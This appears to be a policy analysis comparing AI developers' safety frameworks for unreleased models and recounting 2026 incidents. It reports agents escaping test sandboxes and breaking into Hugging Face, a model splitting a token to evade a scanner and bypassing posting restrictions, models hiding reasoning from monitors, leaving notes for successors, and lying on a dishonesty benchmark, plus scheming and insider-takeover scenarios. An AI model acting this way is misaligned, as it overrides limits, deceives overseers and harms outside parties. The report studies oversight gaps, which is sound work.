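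Meta defines development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before it is deployed, so the duty to halt development doesn't cover research use of a finished model. Any limit on that use would have to come from the rules on deployment.

Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk decides whether a model may be deployed. The chief AI officer supervises the director and is responsible for the whole evaluation process. For each release, Meta publishes a preparedness report, which includes evidence from any earlier internal deployment. For models that only its staff use, it promises to assess catastrophic risk regularly and give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate". The public might therefore learn about a risky internal model only when Meta releases it, whereas Anthropic has to publish its analysis of some internal models.

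Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the first under the new framework, covers loss of control as well as the two kinds of misuse. Meta concluded that the remaining risk of deploying Muse Spark in Meta AI, its public assistant, was acceptable. That conclusion is about a product, so it is not evidence of how Meta decides when its own researchers may use a model.

### xAI's ceiling on dishonesty

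xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, relied on a single number to judge the risk of losing control of its models. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, set the limit on a benchmark called MASK. The benchmark compares what a model answers when someone asks it a question neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. A prompt might, for example, tell the model to defend a company whose product it knows to be faulty. xAI counted the share of questions on which a model had a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it. Its criterion for deployment was a rate of "less than 1 out of 2".

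Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported that a new coding model had lied on 71.9% of questions. xAI still released the model to business customers and through partner companies.

xAI gave reasons for not being worried. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it teaches the model to answer every question that shows no clear intent to do something prohibited. It did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. It also considered the overall risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 in the abilities that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

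The blog AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit had no exception for what a model is used for or how capable it is. The sentence that sets the limit has no such exception, but the section on deployment decisions says that the benefits of a particular type of release might conceivably outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. xAI's example there was a model with cyber skills that would help trusted defenders, and xAI did not invoke the passage in the model card. Still, the passage is so broad that xAI could use it to excuse almost any result, so the limit was weak even before xAI exceeded it.

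The blog's more basic objection was that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The benchmark tests what a model asserts in a conversation, not what it does over a long task, so a model can score well and still sabotage its developer's work. A high dishonesty rate is still a concern, though. For internal use, xAI's exception for coding is odd, because models help with code more than with any other part of AI research. A model that falsely reports that its code passed a test can mislead researchers about an experiment. xAI ran MASK without the tools a coding agent normally uses, so the 71.9% rate doesn't show how often the model would make such false reports.

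Meta uses the same benchmark as one of its illustrative criteria for models that reach certain checkpoints in its loss-of-control tests, and would accept a score of at least 40%. If the score is the share of questions on which the model does not lie, as "at least" suggests, a model could lie on up to 60% of them, more than xAI allowed. But Meta combines the score with many other tests, while xAI had no other numerical limit for loss of control.

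### What remains in xAI's 2026 framework

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which succeeded this document and was last updated on 30 December, kept the ceiling. xAI also added a rule that, for internal use, it reviews catastrophic risks "like oversight evasion before extensive rollout". xAI wrote the framework to comply with California's SB 53, and the word "extensive" leaves the same gap for small research teams as "extensively" does in that law. But the rule required a review before at least some internal use.

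Half a year later, xAI dropped both its ceiling on dishonesty and its rule specifically for internal use. Neither appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June. The two 2025 versions had also listed measures of how far xAI automates AI research, such as the share of its code that its models write, among the things it might publish. The new version omits these. It follows the categories of the EU's Code of Practice, namely weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and has no threshold for AI research. Unlike Meta's framework, xAI's has no log of changes, so readers have to compare the versions to see what was removed.

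The new version has a general rule that could cover internal use. xAI promises not to go ahead with developing, marketing or using a model unless it finds the risks acceptable. Taken literally, this rule is broader than the one it replaced, because it covers development and every kind of use.

xAI runs the evaluations behind the decision before "the wider deployment" of its models and requires them for public release, but it sets no deadline for models that staff use internally. It may choose to run smaller evaluations if integrating a model into its own systems materially increases the risk, as could happen when staff use it for research. If a system becomes dangerous while running, xAI "may" shut it down temporarily. For example, if staff started using a coding model in May and xAI planned to release it in August, the December version would have required xAI to review the model before rolling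 it out extensively in May. Under the June version, xAI could argue that the evaluations are due in August.

Outsiders cannot tell what risk xAI would find unacceptable. In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model was below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, but the June framework gives no figures for such thresholds. On a revised version of MASK, Grok 4.6 had a dishonesty rate of 1.9%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. These rates cannot be compared with the 71.9%, because the revised test no longer counts obvious role-play as lying.

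xAI also measures research automation, though its model card presents this as a strength and not as a danger. The "R&D enablement" section describes tests of how well Grok can automate parts of training and evaluating new versions of itself. One internal benchmark consists of 29 tasks that xAI's engineers commonly do, such as finding out why a training run rewards cheating. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1% and Grok 4.5 scored 57.1%, a difference of slightly more than one task.

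In a second exercise, xAI asked an earlier version of Grok 4.6 to make its own chat service run faster. In five hours the model worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven changes to the code. Three of them now run in the public Grok service, where together they speed up prompt processing by 3.1% and answer generation by 1.5%. These gains are small and affect the cost of running a model, not the pace of research. But the model worked on the company's systems while it was still in development, so this was internal use as well as a test. The card does not mention a risk review before the exercise. xAI also used Grok 4.5 to produce some of the examples on which it trained Grok 4.6.

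Nothing in the June framework would have required xAI to hold back either use because of its effect on AI research. If Grok became good enough to replace xAI's research engineers, the company would have to ask whether the general risk of losing control was still acceptable, but the framework described no level of ability that would trigger that question.

### Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese developers

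Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all had frameworks at the time of METR's December 2025 survey. Amazon's AI research threshold described AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. A model could speed up Amazon's research a great deal without reaching this threshold if people still directed the work. Microsoft tracked advanced autonomy, the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. Nvidia had no AI research threshold. METR notes that Nvidia's framework emphasises risks in particular domains and does not focus solely on catastrophes.

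Microsoft's and Nvidia's conditions for halting development could apply before a release, while Amazon's conditions covered only deployment. METR's count of these conditions does not separate internal from external deployment, so it does not show whether Amazon or Microsoft had to meet any condition before staff began using a model.

The survey of twelve companies did not include Mistral, the leading French developer, or any of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some of them may have published a framework since. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits signatories to writing a safety framework but does not always require them to publish it in full.

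The closest Chinese equivalent is a framework for managing frontier risks, published in 2025 by the research institute Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. One of the dangers it covers is uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. Its "red lines" are outcomes that nobody should accept, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings that combine a model's abilities with the setting it works in and the source of the threat. These lines determine how a developer should deploy the model. Later tests of this danger looked at agents that expand their own memory and tools without supervision, which is a different problem from researchers using a model to train its successor faster. The framework is a proposal and does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

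Some developers' lack of a published framework also affects companies that have one. One of Anthropic's promises to delay depends on evidence about the safety of every close competitor, and such evidence would be hard to get for a competitor without a public framework.

### The frameworks compared

The table describes each developer's latest framework, except for Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, where it describes the versions in METR's survey. "Unclear" means that the answer can't be determined from the count of halting conditions. The second column covers only duties that take effect before staff use a model, so it leaves out reports that a company publishes afterwards and voluntary measures outside the framework, such as Anthropic's waiting period.

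| Developer | AI research threshold | Duty before internal use | Duty to stop development | Date of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No fixed test or safety argument | Only in scenarios that depend on competitors | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes, at two levels | Tests of significant new agents; security at High | Yes, at Critical, until it has specified safeguards | 15 April 2025 |
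| Google DeepMind | Yes, at two levels | Approval of high-risk uses at certain levels | Only if security is inadequate | 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Yes, within loss of control | Validated safeguards at High, on the natural reading | Yes, at Critical, until safeguards work | 7 April 2026 |
| xAI | No | Only a general rule that risks must be acceptable | Only the same general rule | 30 June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes, within advanced autonomy | Unclear | Yes | 2025 |
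| Amazon | Yes | Unclear | No | 2025 |
| Nvidia | No | Unclear | Yes | 2025 |
| Mistral | No framework in METR's survey | None known | None known | None |
| Large Chinese developers | No company framework in METR's survey | None known | None known | None |

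## Why do critics call unreleased models the main gap, and what do companies reply?

Most frameworks require more of a company before it releases a model than before its own staff start using it. Critics think this neglects the period in which the worst dangers could begin. The companies accept part of the criticism, but argue that a model is easier to control inside the company and that they find its flaws by using it there.

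### The critics' argument

The fullest version of the critics' argument comes from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes two scenarios. In one, people lose control of AI systems because a company uses them to automate its research. In the other, a few people inside the company keep control and use the systems to gain power that nobody outside can see or check.

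Both scenarios start from the company's incentives. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company in internal use than on the market. Keeping the model back also stops rivals from using it. Stix and colleagues therefore expect developers to use a growing number of models only internally, perhaps for as long as the models are in service. In 2025 they found little public evidence about this, but cited GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before the public did. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

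A model that speeds up research does so from the day researchers get it. Stix and colleagues give an example that uses algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given result. They start from an estimate that this efficiency triples every year, and suppose that a new model raises the yearly gain to ninefold. The time *t*, in years, that it takes to make a normal year's progress is then

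$$9^{t} = 3, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Stix and colleagues assume a company that makes a year of progress in six months. They call this tripling the rate, but the pace doubles in the sense Anthropic uses for its threshold. The company then replaces its model with the better successor, which may shorten the cycle again and leave less time to test each new model. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at a similar pace, though AI did not cause all of the speedup.

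METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model at release can be too late, because a company can endanger the public just by having a powerful model. Thieves may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them because the main risk is to buyers, and the same approach would suit AI if most of the harm came from customers. METR compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where society demands strong security long before there is any product.

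A flawed model could also damage its successors. Stix and colleagues are most worried about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In their example, a developer gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developer gives it more resources and freedom. When ethics reviews and human objections slow it down, it finds ways around them, and each success reinforces the habit. By the time anyone notices, the model may have changed the monitoring systems, undermined safety research and influenced how the company trains the next model.

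Transformer describes a less dramatic version, in which a model falsifies a few numbers, hides an inconvenient result or steers researchers towards dead ends. This would be hard to catch because researchers don't know the right answer in advance. It would also be hard to undo, because even if the company withdrew the faulty model, its influence could remain in the next one.

The evidence for this step is only partial. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about escaping the company's restrictions. The notes suggest that a model might try to influence its successors, but not that this one succeeded.

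Outsiders would probably not notice any of this in time. Anyone can test a released model, and building data centres leaves visible signs. But Stix and colleagues point out that a company could improve its models quickly through better software alone, which might produce no visible warning. Late disclosure makes this worse. By Transformer's count, OpenAI waited at least ten weeks to tell the public that an internal model had got around its restrictions and posted results online. During that time, it celebrated the model's work in mathematics without mentioning the problem.

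The scenario about insiders is the most speculative. In the example that Stix and colleagues give, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model. A coup normally needs many people, some of whom may refuse or reveal the plan, but a small group with very capable AI would need far fewer. The group might start without bad intentions, and its aims could drift over time. METR makes the more modest claim that society probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use incredibly powerful AI systems. By June 2026, Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* was calling decisions about access to frontier models "a new form of power".

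A small real example shows how easily someone can tilt a model. Stix and colleagues mention a press report from early 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 had at one point been instructed to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed it. Outsiders had a chance to notice because Grok 3 was a public product, but they would have had no such chance with an internal model.

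### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, unreleased models harmed another company, giving critics a clear example. OpenAI was running several of its models on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model called Internal Model 1, which is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had never intended to release this model and had since deactivated it. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part.

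The agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and, from 10 July, broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for its messaging platform. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also used four accounts on other services and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

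The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to write the company's analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they carried on without improving their scores because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it. Some agents recognised that the others' actions were unauthorised and refused to join in.

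Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI only connected it with its own test four days later. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

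The incident is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders long before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it in Transformer to a new aeroplane that crashes into bystanders on a test flight. The incident also supports a 2025 guess by Stix and colleagues that companies might protect internal models less well than public ones. OpenAI had left its usual protections off to measure the models' full capabilities.

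But the incident is much weaker evidence about the use of models for AI research. OpenAI was testing Internal Model 1, not using it to build its successor, when the model attacked Hugging Face, and the first signs of trouble had come earlier, during training. A pledge to keep new models out of research until their safeguards were adequate would not have stopped this test and might even have required it, since a company has to measure a model's abilities before it can decide which safeguards the model needs. METR itself recommends testing earlier. The incident shows that such tests need strong isolation and monitoring of their own. Anthropic learned a similar lesson that summer. After disclosing three incidents in July, it temporarily stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

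The case that Transformer criticised OpenAI for disclosing late is closer to research use. It involved a model built to work by itself for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company tried the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to adjust the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions so that it could follow the contest's instructions.

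OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite the post, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. So an unreleased model did a small amount of useful AI research and broke a rule in the process, and its idea reached a competitor's model. This too was a test, on a very small language model, and the harm was slight.

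### The companies' replies

OpenAI's main reply is that inside the company, a model has few users and can be watched closely. It cites the same long-running model, saying that limited, monitored staff access let it notice the unwanted behaviour and withdraw the model. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and built a monitor that looks at the whole course of a task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It gave staff limited access again and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

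This is good evidence that monitoring can work and that a company will sometimes give up a useful tool. Roon, an OpenAI employee quoted in Transformer, thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system "at expense to internal acceleration". However, OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it connected its own models with the attack on Hugging Face. Both can be true because the company had deliberately left the new safeguards off during the test, so monitoring protected staff use but left a gap at an earlier stage.

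OpenAI also gives reasons to think that better coverage would have helped. It says a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. It also says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they would probably do less well against an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the signs in May.

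A model with few human users can still do a lot of work, as with Anthropic's roughly 30,000 simultaneous agents. Agents that do research may also need access to the company's code, computing power and training systems, which no customer gets. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, agrees that these problems will grow as models improve, and thinks the solution is careful measurement, monitoring and transparency.

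METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the best outside evidence on how well these controls worked before the summer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. This supports the companies' position for early 2026. However, METR expected the danger to increase substantially within months, and the agents' message board at OpenAI began to form in May.

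Monitoring may also be getting harder. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a misleading version of it for their monitors. Outsiders cannot check the claim because she relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. But the results of OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were consistent with it.

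A second reply is that a company has to use a model to find its faults. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that test conditions never quite match those of real work. The long-running model's failures support this, since existing tests had not revealed them. A rule that banned all internal use until a company knew every fault would therefore prevent the company from finding some of them.

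This reply justifies letting a small group use the model under close monitoring, with the ability to stop. It does not justify having the whole research staff use the model at full speed to build its successor in the same weeks. Anthropic's waiting period separates these two uses by exempting safety work. The reply also does not justify a company keeping the faults it finds to itself for ten weeks.

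Companies can also argue that misuse is a much greater risk after release, when anyone with bad intentions can try the model. As evidence, they can cite Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), which reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models" over the preceding months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of which involved stolen customer credentials. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and calls it probably necessary.

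Critics have no good case for weakening the duties at release, but protection against misuse by strangers does little about faster AI research or a model that sabotages its successor. If release is the main danger, the safest course is never to release the best models, which people who hold that view may not want. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated doing this. Stix and colleagues warned of the same outcome, though they expected competition to cause it rather than safety concerns. Anthropic's spokesperson disagreed that withholding models would be enough, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

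The last reply is about competition, which was also Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy in February. A company that keeps its best model from its own researchers while rivals use theirs will fall behind, and may then have less influence on how safely the industry develops AI. But what the companies did in 2026 suggests that they can tolerate short delays. OpenAI slowed its own frontier research after the attack and acknowledged a "significant cost", and Anthropic put off training its next model. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The newspaper does not give their severity, but so many issues make it harder to trust the internal controls Anthropic had before the delay.

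The companies have not shown how far a delay sets them back against their rivals, whose secrecy makes this hard to measure. Critics distrust voluntary restraint because of the same competition. Several employees Mills spoke to also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

### What remains for a company that already reviews internal use

By late 2026, OpenAI and Google both reviewed at least some internal uses in advance. If such a review is thorough and the monitoring works, it addresses much of the risk that a misaligned model will do harm while staff use it. But the review doesn't cover training and testing, which come before it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those stages.

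A review may make internal use much safer, but it does little to reduce the acceleration before release. In the earlier example of a model that doubles the pace of research and goes on sale on day 90, a ten-day review would cut the extra progress only from 89 days to 79.

It also does little about insiders, because the people who approve the model's use are mostly the people who benefit from it. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up separate internal bodies to approve and supervise internal use, and test models for scheming before that use begins. Even then, outsiders would have to trust the company's account. When OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate the attack, it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026), although the agents had left their first message for one another on 12 May.

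How much this gap matters depends mostly on whether faster research is dangerous in itself. People who worry chiefly about misbehaving models can be fairly satisfied with a good review, strict isolation during tests and constant monitoring, but those who worry that abilities will grow faster than people can test them will want a limit on research use even for a model that passes every check. Some people inside the companies now lean towards the second view. Mills reports that in September Anthropic's alignment lead quoted Amodei's essay on pacing AI and wrote that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

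## When companies halted internal work in 2026, did their pledges cause it?

The pledges mostly did not cause the halts. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at least seven halts to internal work in 2026. OpenAI cited a framework threshold for its August pause on Astra and gave the same threshold as one of two reasons for a pause in training that month. Four other halts followed incidents, and Anthropic chose its autumn delay, which its published policy did not require. Neither company is known to have cited an AI research threshold for any of the seven.

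| Company and date | Internal work that stopped | Length | Reason given | Threshold cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Staff use of one long-running model | Over several weeks before disclosure | The model got around restrictions | None |
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models running code or internet tools in research clusters | Varied by job | The attack on Hugging Face | None |
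| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra work below a new security standard | Varied by job | Possible Critical ability in cybersecurity | Critical, cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The attack and the Astra finding | Critical, cybersecurity, as one of two reasons |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude | None known |
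| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | None known |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 November | Pre-training of the next model; full internal deployment of another | At least six weeks for pre-training | A higher standard of security and alignment | None known |

### OpenAI from the spring to August

The first halt concerned the long-running model that posted its results on GitHub against instructions. Among other incidents, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them, and a scanner blocked the attempt after spotting an authentication token, a string of characters that grants access. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them at the last moment. It wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past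 the scanner.

Because of incidents like these, OpenAI stopped staff from using the model but continued to train it. OpenAI did not say when the halt began or how long it lasted, only that limited access had resumed several weeks before 20 July.

A wider halt began right after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly", then checked the remaining jobs one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

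This halt must have slowed AI research, since models can't run experiments without executing code. But OpenAI called it because of worries about the security of its clusters. A job could resume as soon as its environment was safe, no matter how much it sped up work on the next model.

The pause on Astra is the clearest case of a pledge causing a company to halt internal work. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements,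 such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and continued the work that did. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The framework's wording is stronger, requiring the company to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only part of the work, which could be consistent with the framework for either of two reasons. OpenAI had not found that Astra was at Critical, only that it might be, so the duty to halt had arguably not begun. Alternatively, the new security requirements may have been the safeguards the framework requires, in which case work that met them could continue. Either way, OpenAI acted before it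 had a firm finding. On 18 August, "a significant number" of jobs involving Astra were still on hold.

That day OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It had used the time to extend its monitoring and to attack its research environments to find weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued.

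OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the attack and the evidence about Astra, but the dates suggest that the attack mattered more at first. OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause as something it had already done. If the pause was over by 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. In that case, the threshold could help explain why the largest run stayed on hold, but not why training stopped. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", so it evidently did not think the framework was enough to deal with what had happened.

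### Anthropic's summer pause and OpenAI's September halt

According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. The company stopped external cyber evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and tools in which a model trains, for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Other training could go on. No published threshold obliged Anthropic to pause, because the version of its policy in force that summer required a delay only in scenarios that depend on competitors.

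OpenAI's September pause restricted internal use more than any other halt of the year. A model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and in response OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. Other reports give 20 September, which fits better, because OpenAI said it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

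A model without tools can still answer a researcher's questions, but it cannot edit a code base, start an experiment or read the results. So for 11 days, OpenAI's researchers could not hand whole pieces of research to the company's best models, though they could presumably still use weaker ones. If the best models had been doubling the pace of research, OpenAI would have lost at most 11 days of extra progress. OpenAI's framework bases its duties on what a model can do and does not require OpenAI to stop work with other models when one escapes, so the pause went well beyond the company's pledge.

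### How OpenAI restarted

OpenAI explained the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The company had cut its training and evaluation environments off from the internet and had teams of agents, running on its strongest models, try to break out of them. Some of this testing must have happened before 1 October, so at least some capable models seem to have kept working with tools during the pause, as part of the work to end it.

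The agents escaped isolation, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the set-up of OpenAI's own services, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. One of the software flaws was in Brotli, a common data-compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the error was a security problem, but that no new version had been released.

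OpenAI fixed what the agents found, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. On 1 October it resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

The company decided for itself that this was enough. It said it had found no path to the internet that its agents could both use easily and hide from the monitors. That is a modest standard, because it allows routes that take some skill to exploit or that the monitors would notice. It also depends on the monitors working. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards,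 but they had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's delays in the autumn

By Anthropic's account, the delay Amodei announced on 30 November did not follow any incident. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic decided that it needed "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pre-training from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

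The second delay, to the full internal deployment of a frontier model, matters more for research use but has received less attention. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions only that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially led to "costly delays". Because Anthropic delayed *full* deployment, some staff may already have had access to the model.

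Much of the work continued. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. A LessWrong reader wondered whether the company had finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. That is possible, as METR had found three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. In that case, postponing the run delayed Anthropic by less than six weeks.

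Moving staff may have slowed research on new capabilities more than postponing the run did. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its teams for pre-training, reinforcement learning and running models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was then moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also begun to assess significant new algorithms before using them in training, to check that they are safe and leave models easy to monitor. That check applies to the results of AI research and does not restrict how researchers use Claude to get them.

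Anthropic decided to delay pre-training at least 15 days before it declared, on 10 November, that it had met its AI research threshold. The delay made headlines three weeks after the declaration, but Tech Trenches found it in the company's stock market filing of 26 October. There, Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to put off pre-training "for more than a month" to protect its weights better against theft. Its executives may have known when they made that decision that the declaration was coming. Even so, the threshold did not oblige them to delay anything unless one of the scenarios about competitors applied.

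Anthropic's autumn delay went further than its policy promises in one respect. Under the policy, a delay depends on how far behind or how careful competitors are, but the autumn delay had no such condition. Tech Trenches had earlier mocked an Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. It wrote that the new pledge "drops the rivals and keeps the exit", because Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start.

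### Halts that stopped only the release

On 28 September, while its September pause was still in force, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Similar behaviour had led OpenAI to withdraw the long-running model from its own staff, but the Astra halt applied to customers. Three days later the company resumed internal use of its frontier models, and the rollout halt did not by itself keep researchers from using Astra.

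Anthropic's hold on Mythos is a longer example. Tech Trenches cites an October post by Amodei, who wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Anthropic's researchers used the model during those four months and it made them 1.5 times as fast, they gained about two months of extra progress on its successors. The company may have lost sales by holding the model back and made up for part of that loss with faster research.

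The pause that Amodei announced in November also covers only general release. According to Tech Trenches, it applies to some newer models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse. Those filters do not limit research by Anthropic's own staff.

### Why thresholds played so small a part

Most of the halts were responses to bad behaviour or weak security, which capability thresholds don't measure. A model that posts to GitHub against instructions may be below every threshold in its developer's framework. Thresholds are meant to make a company prepare for what a model could do, but a company that prepares badly or underestimates the model first learns of the problem when it happens.

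The Astra pause is an example of what a threshold can add. OpenAI had written down the level and the duty attached to it years or months beforehand, and it acted within a day of reaching its conclusion, before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. It is hard to say how much credit the framework deserves, because OpenAI would probably have restricted a model this good at hacking anyway. Eighteen days earlier, it had connected its own agents with the Hugging Face attack, and it was already tightening its research environments. The framework probably made the restriction prompt and public. Even with the framework in place, OpenAI's leadership could have rejected its safety committee's recommendations.

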